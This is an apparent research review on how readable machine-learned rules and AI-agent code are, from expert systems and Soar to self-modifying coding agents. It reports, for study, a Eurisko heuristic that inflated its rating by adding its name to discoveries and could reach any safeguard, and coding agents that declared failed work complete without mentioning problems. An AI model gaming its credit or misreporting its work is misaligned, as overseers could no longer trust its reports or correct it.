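*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), by Michie's student Alen Shapiro, describes how productivity fell in 1975 at a Hoogovens steel mill that had installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs, so they stood back and intervened too late. Michie and Hayes-Michie, in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), considered it dangerous to automate tasks like air-traffic control with rules that only a computer can interpret.

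Shapiro studied whether White, moving next, can win a chess ending with a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen against Black's king and rook. The ending has 209,718 legal positions, and none of the chess books he consulted covered it. Using 36 tests of a position, ID3 produced 50 different decision trees that were right every time, with an average of 95.6 nodes.

To get trees that people could read, Shapiro had people fix the structure first, a method he developed with Tim Niblett, another of Michie's students. An expert splits the question into smaller ones and supplies examples for each. ID3 learns a small tree for every question, and each finished tree then serves as a single test in the tree above it. Shapiro's solution has nine trees. One of them decides whether Black can usefully delay the pawn's promotion. Roughly, the answer is yes if

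- Black is threatening checkmate,
- the white king is blocking the pawn,
- White has to get out of check,
- Black is threatening to attack the king and the new queen together, or
- promoting the pawn would run into a hidden check.

Shapiro concluded that people can process a tree if it is a straight sequence of tests like this one, with no more than about seven tests.

The structure took a lot of work. After four weeks, the rules were right on 99.1% of positions, and fixing nearly all the rest took another six weeks. But the structure also contained much of the knowledge. With it, 61 examples were enough for a perfect solution, while trees learned from the same examples without it were right on only 72% of positions. Always guessing "won" would be right on 62%. Perfect trees without the structure needed about 15% less computation to run, but Shapiro thought that a small advantage to give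 up for rules that people could understand.

Short trees didn't guarantee readable rules, however. For the simpler ending of king and pawn against king, Shapiro had a database of every result, and he often altered a test to correct a single error. The trees stayed short, but some of the tests became "cumbersome and internally opaque". In the rook ending, the system also classified two checkmates correctly for the wrong reason, because other tests determined the answer before the checkmate test was reached. An auditor who looked only at the answers would have missed this.

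The method also depends on having an expert who can divide up the problem. Michie and Hayes-Michie asked thirteen grandmasters to split into phases a very long winning line from an ending with two bishops against a queen. Only three responded, and all three asked to keep their comments private. Gaines later reworked Shapiro's rook ending using rules with exceptions, and an automatic method found a structure very similar to the one the experts had helped build. This suggests that a machine can sometimes find the structure itself, though people had supplied the tests it arranged.

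### How size and layout affect readers

Later studies tested readers directly. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule…*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave 51 business students decision rules about credit in several layouts. The students answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident. The tables probably helped because they had exactly one entry for each case, so the students never had to work out which of several rules applied.

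For *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a reader had to go to answer the question. An auditor's questions, such as whether the tree ever turns away someone over 80, may require checking many paths to the bottom.

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six online experiments with 150 people each. Participants used small sets of rules about an alien's meals or medicines to predict an output, check a proposed one, or judge whether changing the input would change the output. Longer rule sets slowed people down, and additional intermediate concepts slowed them down more, though accuracy changed much less. People also took longer when a concept had its own definition than when the rules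 spelled it out each time. So when a system invents a predicate, the new definition can slow readers down even if it shortens the rules.

These rule sets were far smaller than the ones that learning systems produce, so the studies don't directly measure how people would cope with thousands of rules. But difficulty increased with size even within the small range tested, so larger sets are unlikely to be easier.

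### Soar and its hundred thousand rules

Soar is a problem-solving system that writes a new rule each time it resolves an impasse, a point where its existing rules don't determine what to do next. At an impasse, it sets up a subgoal and searches for an answer. It then traces which of the facts it had before the impasse led to that answer, and stores a rule that goes straight from those facts to the answer. Soar's developers call this *chunking*, and each new rule a chunk.

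Suppose Soar used facts C, D, E and F to derive H and I, and then used H and I to derive J. The chunk it learns is "if C, D, E and F, then J". Leaving out H and I saves time, but it also hides from the reader why the four facts lead to J.

Chunking adds rules but never edits or deletes them. Unlike Eurisko, an earlier program that revised its own rules, Soar can't inspect its rules, only run them.

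A few chunks, or learned rules, can be enough to slow a system down. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured Soar on eight tasks before and after learning. On a magic-square puzzle, it learned five rules that cut the number of actions to less than a sixth, but each action took about 25 times as long, so the total time spent matching rules quadrupled.

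The rules were slow to match because their conditions could match in so many ways. For example, a rule might look for a six-step route through a network in which each point connects to four others. The rule needs only about one line per step, but the system may have to consider 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, routes. A reader can understand what such a rule does and still not know how long it will take. Tambe and colleagues found the problem in only four of several dozen Soar tasks.

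Other Soar systems learned far more rules. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) studied one that worked out how to route messages to the right people in a large organisation. It started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more while solving 200 problems. On a separate set of test problems, the learned rules cut the number of steps to about a seventh. But only 10.3% of them fired on a later problem among the 200, partly because the rules learned last had few chances to fire. An auditor reading all 10,112 would have spent most of her time on rules that the system had never used again. The system later reached 113,938 learned rules, which *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* describes as the most an AI system had ever learned.

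Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, examined seven systems that had each learned over 100,000 rules. One, which sorted objects into classes, started with 48 handwritten rules and learned 154,251. Doorenbos prints one of its rules with a translation, which reads, in shortened form: if the object's description has six features, and feature five is 10, feature three is 6, feature one is 1, feature zero is 1, feature two is 0 and feature four is 8, predict class seven.

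This rule is clear, and Doorenbos explains that the others have the same form with different features and values. But the system tries more specific rules first, so a rule that tests seven features could override this one. A reader would have to check this rule against the rest to know whether it ever determines the result.

Doorenbos clearly looked at some of the learned rules, but used an example to explain why the systems slowed down as they learned. The research measured speed and reuse, and didn't test whether people could follow the rules. Reading all 154,251 rules at one per minute would take over a year of full-time work, not counting time spent comparing them.

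People tend to write rules that are easier to keep apart, usually by splitting a task into small subproblems and writing a few rules for each. In handwritten systems with between about 100 and 1,000 rules, a change to one fact typically affected only 20 to 30 of them. In the learned systems it affected around 10,000 on average, because so many rules mentioned the same general facts. A rule counts as affected if the fact matches one of its conditions, even if the rule doesn't fire. The learned rules were also longer. In a system that scheduled work for a windshield factory, the average rule had 9 conditions before learning and 43 afterwards.

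### XCON, the handwritten comparison

Handwritten rules can also become hard to manage. In 1992, the only rule system of this type that Doorenbos and colleagues knew to have more than 10,000 rules was XCON, which the computer maker Digital used to configure customers' orders. It had 6,200 rules when Soloway, Bachant and Jensen assessed it in 1987, and about half of them changed every year. It still performed well, but engineers were finding it increasingly hard to change and were rewriting it in a new language that made its structure more explicit. So some of the difficulty comes with any large set of rules, whoever writes them.

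The main difference is speed. According to Shapiro, engineers in the early 1980s considered one finished rule per person per day adequate progress. At that rate, one person would need about 46 years to write 10,112 rules. The message-routing system learned that many in roughly 27 hours of computing time, judging by its average time per step. People at least had to think about each XCON rule as they added it, whereas Soar can use a chunk that nobody has looked at.

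### NELL, whose rules people checked

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a system at Carnegie Mellon University, is a rare case in which people checked learned rules before use. NELL extracted claims from web pages, such as which athletes play for which teams. One component used patterns in these claims to propose general rules, such as that an athlete who plays in the NBA plays basketball.

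In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010), Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues report on the first 67 days of their system, NELL. Its rule-learning component proposed an average of 66.5 new rules per batch. A person checked each batch in a few minutes and approved 92% of the rules overall. Of the approved rules, 12% led to at least one candidate belief that no other rule had produced, and those rules produced about 70 such beliefs each.

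That is a good result for a few minutes' work, but the conditions were favourable. The names came from everyday life, the rules were short, and anyone who follows sport can judge the NBA rule in seconds. A few seconds is enough to spot an implausible rule, but not to work out how a rule will combine with hundreds of others.

Checking the rules also didn't keep the whole system accurate. Estimated accuracy fell from 90% for beliefs added in the first third of the run to 57% for those added in the last third. Most beliefs came from components that extracted facts from text, so the approved rules were probably not the main cause. But one error could lead to another. In 2010 *The New York Times* reported that NELL had classified internet cookies as baked goods and then inferred that computer files were probably baked goods too. By then, the researchers had begun spending about five minutes every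 two weeks on each category and relation, correcting obvious mistakes.

### Agents that write their own playbooks

LLM agents now write rules for themselves in ordinary English. The rules may be a *playbook* of advice, a *memory* of earlier tasks, or *skills*, which are instructions for a particular kind of job. The agent reads some or all of them before its next task. Each note is easier to read than any rule in XCS or Soar, but how the notes combine is less clear. For example, a coding agent might write "always run the full test suite" in March and "skip the slow tests" in May. An ordered list or a set of weights would settle which one applies. Without either, the LLM decides each time, and a person can't work out its decision from the text.

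These playbooks can also lose their contents. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps, with an LLM rewriting its entire playbook after each task. By step 60 the playbook had grown to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the LLM condensed the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had managed with no playbook. The shorter playbook would have been much quicker to read, but it left out most of what the agent had learned.

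Zhang and colleagues instead stored the advice as separate numbered items, each with a count of how often it had helped or harmed. The system adds or edits a few items at a time and removes near-duplicates. This prevented the collapse and improved results. They point out that people can read such a playbook and delete parts of it, but their experiments measured the agent's success, not how well people understood its advice.

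A memory can cause errors even if it never collapses. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task resembles a stored one, agents tend to produce a similar answer. If the stored answer was wrong, the error spreads, and the agent may save the new mistake as another example. Agents that stored every record did worse than agents that stored only those that passed a strict check. For an auditor, a single bad record can therefore matter more than its share of the text suggests.

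Agents also cannot yet reliably judge which instructions are worth writing down. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents using no skills, skills selected by people, and skills the agents had written themselves. The selected skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while the self-written ones did not help on average. Short, focused skills also worked better than comprehensive documentation, so skills that are easier to read may also be more useful.

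The numbered playbook's counts of help and harm serve a similar purpose to fitness in XCS, and removing near-duplicates is a form of compaction. But XCS can check exactly which inputs two rules match, while the playbook system has to estimate whether two English sentences mean the same thing. "Run the slow tests before every release" and "Skip the slow tests before every release" differ by one word, so a tool that measures similarity could mark them as duplicates and delete either one.

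## What repeated revision does to code written by AI agents

Playbooks are a by-product of an agent's work, and the main product is code. The agent may extend that code many times, each time starting from the version it last wrote.

Human-written programs also suffer from this. In the 1970s Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied how IBM's operating system OS/360 changed from release to release, and Lehman later proposed several "laws of software evolution". The law of continuing change is that a program in real use must keep changing or become less and less useful. The law of increasing complexity is that those changes make the program more complex unless someone works to prevent it. Lehman meant the laws for programs that are part of some human activity. A programmer can finish a formula for the six-input multiplexer because the problem never changes, but software for admitting patients has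 to keep up with new drugs, staff and regulations.

Human code, the baseline for comparison, is therefore also getting worse. The important questions are whether agents' code gets worse faster and whether agents do the work that would prevent it.

### Programs that agents extend step by step

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents build programs in stages called checkpoints. It has 36 problems, with 196 checkpoints in total. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. At later checkpoints the agent has to add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, then support for three more languages.

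The agent receives a description of the program's external behaviour and decides how to organise the code. It sees no tests. At each checkpoint it starts a new session with only the files from the previous one, so it has to build on its early decisions without remembering why it made them.

The researchers measured two properties of the code. **Structural erosion** is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function *f* gets a mass,

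mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines in *f*)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Here is an invented search tool, before and after an agent adds two languages:

| Function | First version | Languages added inside `search` | Languages added as new functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load` | 3 × √9 = 9 | 9 | 9 |
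| `search` | 8 × √25 = 40 | 14 × √49 = 98 | 40 |
| `report` | 2 × √16 = 8 | 8 | 8 |
| `search_js` | | | 5 × √16 = 20 |
| `search_cpp` | | | 5 × √16 = 20 |
| Total mass | 57 | 115 | 97 |
| Erosion | 0 | 98/115 = 0.85 | 0 |

Both extended versions could pass the same tests, but in the eroded one, a programmer has to read all of `search` to learn how the tool handles JavaScript. The example also shows a weakness of the measure, since a single function that crosses the threshold in a small program can move the score from 0 to nearly 1.

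**Verbosity** is the share of a program's lines that duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. If a 200-line program has 60 wasteful lines and 40 duplicates, and 20 lines are both, its verbosity is (60 + 40 − 20)/200 = 0.40.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In the first version of the benchmark (March 2026, 20 problems and 93 checkpoints), the figures were 80% and 89.8%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. No model solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints.

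One of the programs, a command-line tool for managing computing resources, shows how this happens. In Opus 4.7's first version, the function `main` had 38 lines and left the reading of the user's options to a standard Python library. By the eighth checkpoint it had 240 lines, and its cyclomatic complexity had grown from 13 to 92. The agent had dropped the library and was reading seven options by hand, with two branches for each, along these lines:

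```python
if arg == "--role":
    role = args[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif arg.startswith("--role="):
    role = arg[7:]
    i += 1
```

Anyone who can read Python can follow this fragment. But to be sure that all seven options work, a reader has to check fourteen such branches for a wrong name or number, whereas one shared function would need checking only once.

This kind of copying drove the rise in verbosity. Structural duplication grew by 96% over a run, while the density of the wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. Unlike the lines that evolutionary search deleted and later restored, these copies stay in the program, where the next reader will see them.

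Late in a run, the lines changed at each checkpoint still amounted to 29.5% of the program on average, so someone who had understood the previous version would have to reread a lot of the code.

### The comparison with human code

To find out how much of this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history.

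| | Human projects | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Erosion rose in | 53% | 77% |
| Verbosity rose in | 68% | 75.5% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |

The human projects only moderately support Lehman's law of increasing complexity, since erosion rose in barely more than half of them. Verbosity rose in almost as large a share of human projects as of agents' programs, but it rose far more slowly in the human projects.

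The growth rates are the weakest part of the comparison. For agents, a step is a major new feature in a young program, while for people it is the gap between two sampled commits, in a project that may have two million lines. The patterns used to detect wasteful code were also based on habits seen in agents, so they may miss wasteful habits peculiar to people. A fairer test would have people work through the same 36 problems. Still, a twofold difference in average erosion is large, and it doesn't depend on the patterns or on the size of a step.

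Verbosity isn't always bad for readers. Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library of AI models, scores 0.451 for verbosity, making it one of the few human projects above the agents' average. It keeps a separate implementation for each family of models, with much of the code duplicated between them. This makes it tedious to fix a bug that appears in every copy, but it should help someone who wants to understand one model without reading the others.

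Agents write tidier code when asked to. The researchers tried an "anti-slop" prompt, with a list of bad habits to avoid, and a "plan-first" prompt, with instructions to make a plan, write a simple solution and then clean it up. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. However, the model fully solved about 18 of the 196 checkpoints instead of 29, and the cost per checkpoint rose by 11%.

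The prompts lowered the starting point but did not stop the growth. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended its runs with better code than it started with. That prompt is a poor test of whether agents can do Lehman's preventive work, because from the second checkpoint on it includes the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features". The plan-first prompt does include an instruction to clean up at every checkpoint, and the code still got worse. In the blog post *agent copy pasta*, about an earlier round of tests, Orlanski calls agents "exceptionally lazy" in how they extend their programs.

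Models have changed since then. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, a public leaderboard for the same benchmark, listed these results in November 2026, with the human averages added here for comparison:

| Model and reasoning effort | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
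| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Human projects | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Verbosity has fallen close to the human level, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort is below it. Erosion has not improved in the same way. The new models still put about 50–70% of a program's complexity into its most complex functions, though Astra and Opus 5.5 put less there when they reason for longer.

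The leaderboard's verbosity column calls for some caution. The leaderboard lists 205 patterns of wasteful code, while the paper has 137. The verbosity scores should include lines that match a pattern, but they are lower than the leaderboard's separate figures for those lines. The table also gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

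### The same task from two histories

Erosion and verbosity describe the form of the code. Another way to judge a program is to see how well the next change goes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain, which uses 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from its own earlier code. The task, agent and hidden tests were the same, so the difference in results measures the effect of the starting code.

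The experiment covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When agents built on their own code, the share of tasks they solved was 5.6 percentage points lower, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because on the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the run in which agents went on to build on their own code did 1.8 points better.

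The researchers then separated the cases in which the agent's earlier code already failed some test from those in which it passed them all. In this table, a task counts as solved only if the tests of the earlier changes pass too:

| Agent's earlier code | Tasks | Solved from developers' code | Solved from own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
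| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Nearly all of the loss comes from code that was already broken. When the earlier code passed its tests, agents did about as well with their own code as with the developers'. The small differences in the last row could easily be due to chance.

One agent's work on a library for reading lists of code changes shows how a defect spreads. The agent was asked to let the library accept a string, but its code dropped the line endings when splitting the string into lines, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to accept strings in a second place. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it found its earlier method, reused it and failed again.

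The agent almost never repaired earlier failures, partly because it could not see the tests it was failing. In an ordinary project, the repository usually contains the tests from earlier changes. An agent that runs them, as Pan and colleagues recommend, would find many of these defects.

Code that passed its tests was not always sound. In another project, the task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks the `xrange` function the library used. The developer defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only where the task required. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. By the third change, code added from the project's history also used `xrange`. It ran on the developer's version, but 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's. The comparison is a little unfair, because people had written the later code with the developer's fix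 already in place. Still, a reader could have seen that the agent had fixed particular lines and left the general problem alone, which the earlier tests did not detect.

### Do passing tests make the code as good as a person's?

Research on slightly older models gives a less favourable answer. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed function bodies from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed all existing tests. An agent then tried to make the project's next real change, starting from the rewritten functions or from the human originals.

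Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) and four benchmarks. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7, and the average across all 16 was a drop of 3.8 points. Standard complexity measures mostly did not explain which changes went wrong. The clearest warning sign was a small difference in how the code checked its input or handled errors. For instance, the original function might raise an error when a patient's name is missing, while the agent's version returns an empty result. If no existing test omits the name, both versions pass, and the problem appears only when a later change relies on the error.

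This result is closer to SWE-Maintain's than it looks. After Pan and colleagues removed a few tasks that the earlier code had already solved or that they could not evaluate, the difference on the new task alone was −1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.8 to +1.6, which is compatible with a three-point disadvantage. The set-ups also differ. Patel and colleagues' agents rewrote whole functions that the next task was likely to touch, while half of the developers' changes in SWE-Maintain were 17 lines or shorter. Patel and colleagues also discarded rewritten functions that already solved the next task, which removed some of the agents' best work. The safest reading is that agent code that passes its tests puts the next agent at a small disadvantage or none.

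Inherited failures matter for the newest models too. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 long tasks, such as writing an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updating it for four later versions. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 did best, completing every step in 18.5% of its attempts. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success but 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Some of that gap must come from the tasks, since a project with one hard step is likely to have others. Nobody ran the same steps from correct code, so the size of that share is unknown.

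Zeng and colleagues also describe agents that treated their earlier code as evidence of what was right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that a program returned "not a number" where the documentation required 0, but left the error in place because the result matched the code from the previous step. It stopped with more than three hours left. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. So someone who relies on an agent's account of a revision, instead of reading or testing the code, will often miss a failure that later steps build on.

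### Why untidy code need not slow the next agent

SlopCodeBench found that the form of agents' code steadily worsens as they revise it, and SWE-Maintain found that this hardly hinders the next agent as long as the tests pass. Both results can be true, because an untidy program can still be easy for an LLM to change.

SlopCodeBench's own data support the same conclusion. A program's erosion had almost no correlation (−0.018) with the share of tests the agent passed at the next checkpoint. Erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), while program length correlated much more strongly (0.502). Pan and colleagues likewise found that none of six properties of earlier changes, including size and complexity, reliably predicted when an agent's own code would hinder its later work. Their analysis included only 36 such cases, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

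The benchmarks also cover different stages of a program's development. In SWE-Maintain, an agent's third change builds on at most two of its earlier changes, in a project that people had structured. In SlopCodeBench, the agent designs the program from scratch and may extend it seven times. The loss in SWE-Maintain grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third, so longer sequences might show effects that don't appear within three changes.

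Neither benchmark tested human readers. An LLM can take in a 240-line function at once and look back at any branch. People are much more limited, and in the studies that Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled, more complex code took people longer to understand. An eroded program therefore probably takes a person longer to read, but the evidence comes from short snippets written by people, not from agents' programs after seven rounds of changes.

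In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues conclude that teams who want to protect later maintenance should keep the earlier tests passing, and needn't review agent code for style or structural drift. This advice is reasonable if other agents will make all the later changes, as in OpenAI's codebase with no human-written lines. It doesn't carry over to an audit, because an auditor needs to find behaviour that nobody thought to test, and structural drift makes that harder even if every test passes.

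### What happened in real projects

Benchmarks leave out the developers who review, correct and tidy up what agents write. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when real projects adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

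The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 50% in projects that adopted Cursor, and by 15% over the same months in similar projects that didn't. The study would attribute the extra 35 percentage points to Cursor, assuming that warnings would otherwise have risen by the same percentage in both groups.

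In the first month, developers in the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but that gain disappeared after two months. Warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and those increases lasted. A further analysis suggested that the accumulated warnings and complexity slowed later work. Some of the extra complexity comes from having more code, but there was still an increase after accounting for the projects' development speed.

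The study shows how adopting a tool affected whole projects, not what the agent's own code was like. A configuration file is only a rough sign that a project used the tool, and half of the projects had three or fewer contributors. Developers could choose only from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models available at the time, and Cursor did not make its agent the default until February 2025, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the agents of late 2026.

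*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with the people who had done the same work. Its benchmark, SWE-STEPS, takes 168 chains of requests from the histories of six well-known Python projects. In the main test, on 15 of these chains, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66% of the requests when each started from clean human code, but 44% when it continued from its own code. For GPT-5.2 Chat, the figures were 56% and 49%.

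Poor code was not the main reason for Sonnet's failures. Another LLM sorted 45 of the failures by cause, and in 20 of those the agent had gone back to working on an earlier request. Unlike the agents in SlopCodeBench, this one kept its conversation from step to step, and the old requests in it evidently caused this mistake.

Shastry and colleagues also tracked the code's complexity and its technical debt, an estimate of the work needed to clean it up. In the three projects they plotted, agents tended to add more complexity than the developers had. In one of them, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven requests, but the technical debt in its code jumped near the end, while the developers' version stayed close to zero. The developers' changes often reduced complexity, perhaps because they tidied up as they worked, doing the preventive work Lehman's law describes. These comparisons come from only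 a few long chains, so they illustrate the pattern but give only a rough measure of it.

The largest field study, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), is also the most favourable to code written by agents. It follows 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five commercial agents and comparable human contributors through review, merging and 90 days of maintenance. None of the five agents' code needed more maintenance per line than human code, and the agents as a group introduced fewer of the patterns that tend to cause security problems. The differences between agents were larger than those between agents and people. Developers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, 1.3 times as often.

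Ninety days is a short time to observe a problem that builds up over many revisions, and maintenance per line is a weak measure of how hard the lines were to read. A low figure could also mean that nobody had looked at the code again. But the maintenance figures describe code that project maintainers had chosen to accept, whereas in SlopCodeBench each version became the starting point for the next, however bad it was.

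## Agents that rewrite their own code

When a coding agent extends a website, the harness that runs the agent usually stays the same. A self-modifying agent also edits its harness, so each edit can affect how it makes later ones. The idea is much older than LLMs. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began building Eurisko, a program whose rules could rewrite its rules, and it soon ran into a problem that current systems have also had.

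### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

Eurisko grew out of AM, which Lenat described in a 1976 thesis. AM started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and some 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, for inventing new ones. It stored the definition of a concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and it could make a new concept by changing a small part of an old program. Here is an edit of that kind, translated into Python. The function checks whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then the rest:

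```python
def same(a, b):
    if not a or not b:
        return a == b
    return a[0] == b[0] and same(a[1:], b[1:])
```

Without `a[0] == b[0] and`, the function ignores the items and returns true for any two lists of the same length. This comes close to the idea of a number, and AM went on to arithmetic and prime numbers.

Unlike AM, Eurisko could change its own heuristics. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why heuristics were harder to change than mathematical concepts. Lisp is built around lists and functions, so a short Lisp program often expresses a mathematical idea, and a small change to it often produces another. The heuristics were much longer pieces of code about how to do research, and a small change to one nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat's remedy was to split each heuristic into many small named parts, such as the condition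 for using it, so that changing one part would again produce something meaningful.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat's team read it and could not see what made it so good. When they watched it run, they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the system made a valuable discovery. Eurisko's heuristics had access to all of its code, including any safeguard, so the team finally put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not change it.

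Outsiders had a different difficulty with AM. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna tried to match Lenat's general description of the program with the detailed account of its rules, and could not. They were working from a description, which can be tidier than the program itself. Self-modification did not cause the problem, because Lenat had written those rules by hand.

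### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

An LLM can write a whole feature at once, with tests, so it does not depend on small random edits that happen to make sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) takes half its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a trial on coding tasks. Each round has five steps:

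1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. High scores raise an agent's chances and existing offspring lower them, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. **Diagnose.** An LLM studies logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes one feature to add, written up like an ordinary programming task.
3. **Edit.** The parent carries out that task on a copy of its own code.
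4. **Test.** The new agent tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get another 140.
5. **Store.** The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks from Python projects, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. About half of the new agents were good enough to store.

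The researchers also ran versions of the search with one part changed. The scores below come from subsets of SWE-bench Verified and of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages:

| Search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

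In the third row, the editing agent never improves, but the score still rises by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. This suggests that most of the gain came from an LLM adding features to a very basic agent, and the rest from better agents making better edits. The exact split is uncertain because the researchers repeated only the full system's run, and only on Polyglot.

The setup in the second row imitates an earlier agent from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). According to Zhou and colleagues, that agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on its own subset of SWE-bench Verified, so always building on the best version can also work.

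### What the edits look like

The edits that improved the DGM added ordinary software features. The agent became able to view part of a file and to replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest. Later versions made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and had a model pick the best attempt. An appendix prints every change on the path to the best agents, in about 14 pages for SWE-bench and 10 for Polyglot. A programmer could read them all in a day.

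The paper also prints two independent attempts at the same feature, finer-grained editing. Agent 24 got a command that replaces a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error. This added 30 lines to the editing tool, and many later improvements built on it. Agent 6 got a more ambitious version with three editing modes and a check on how similar the old and new files were. It added 162 lines, which doubled the tool's length. One of its modes works roughly like this:

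```python
if action == "delete":
    text = text.replace(old, "")
elif action in ["insert", "replace"]:
    text = text.replace(old, new)
```

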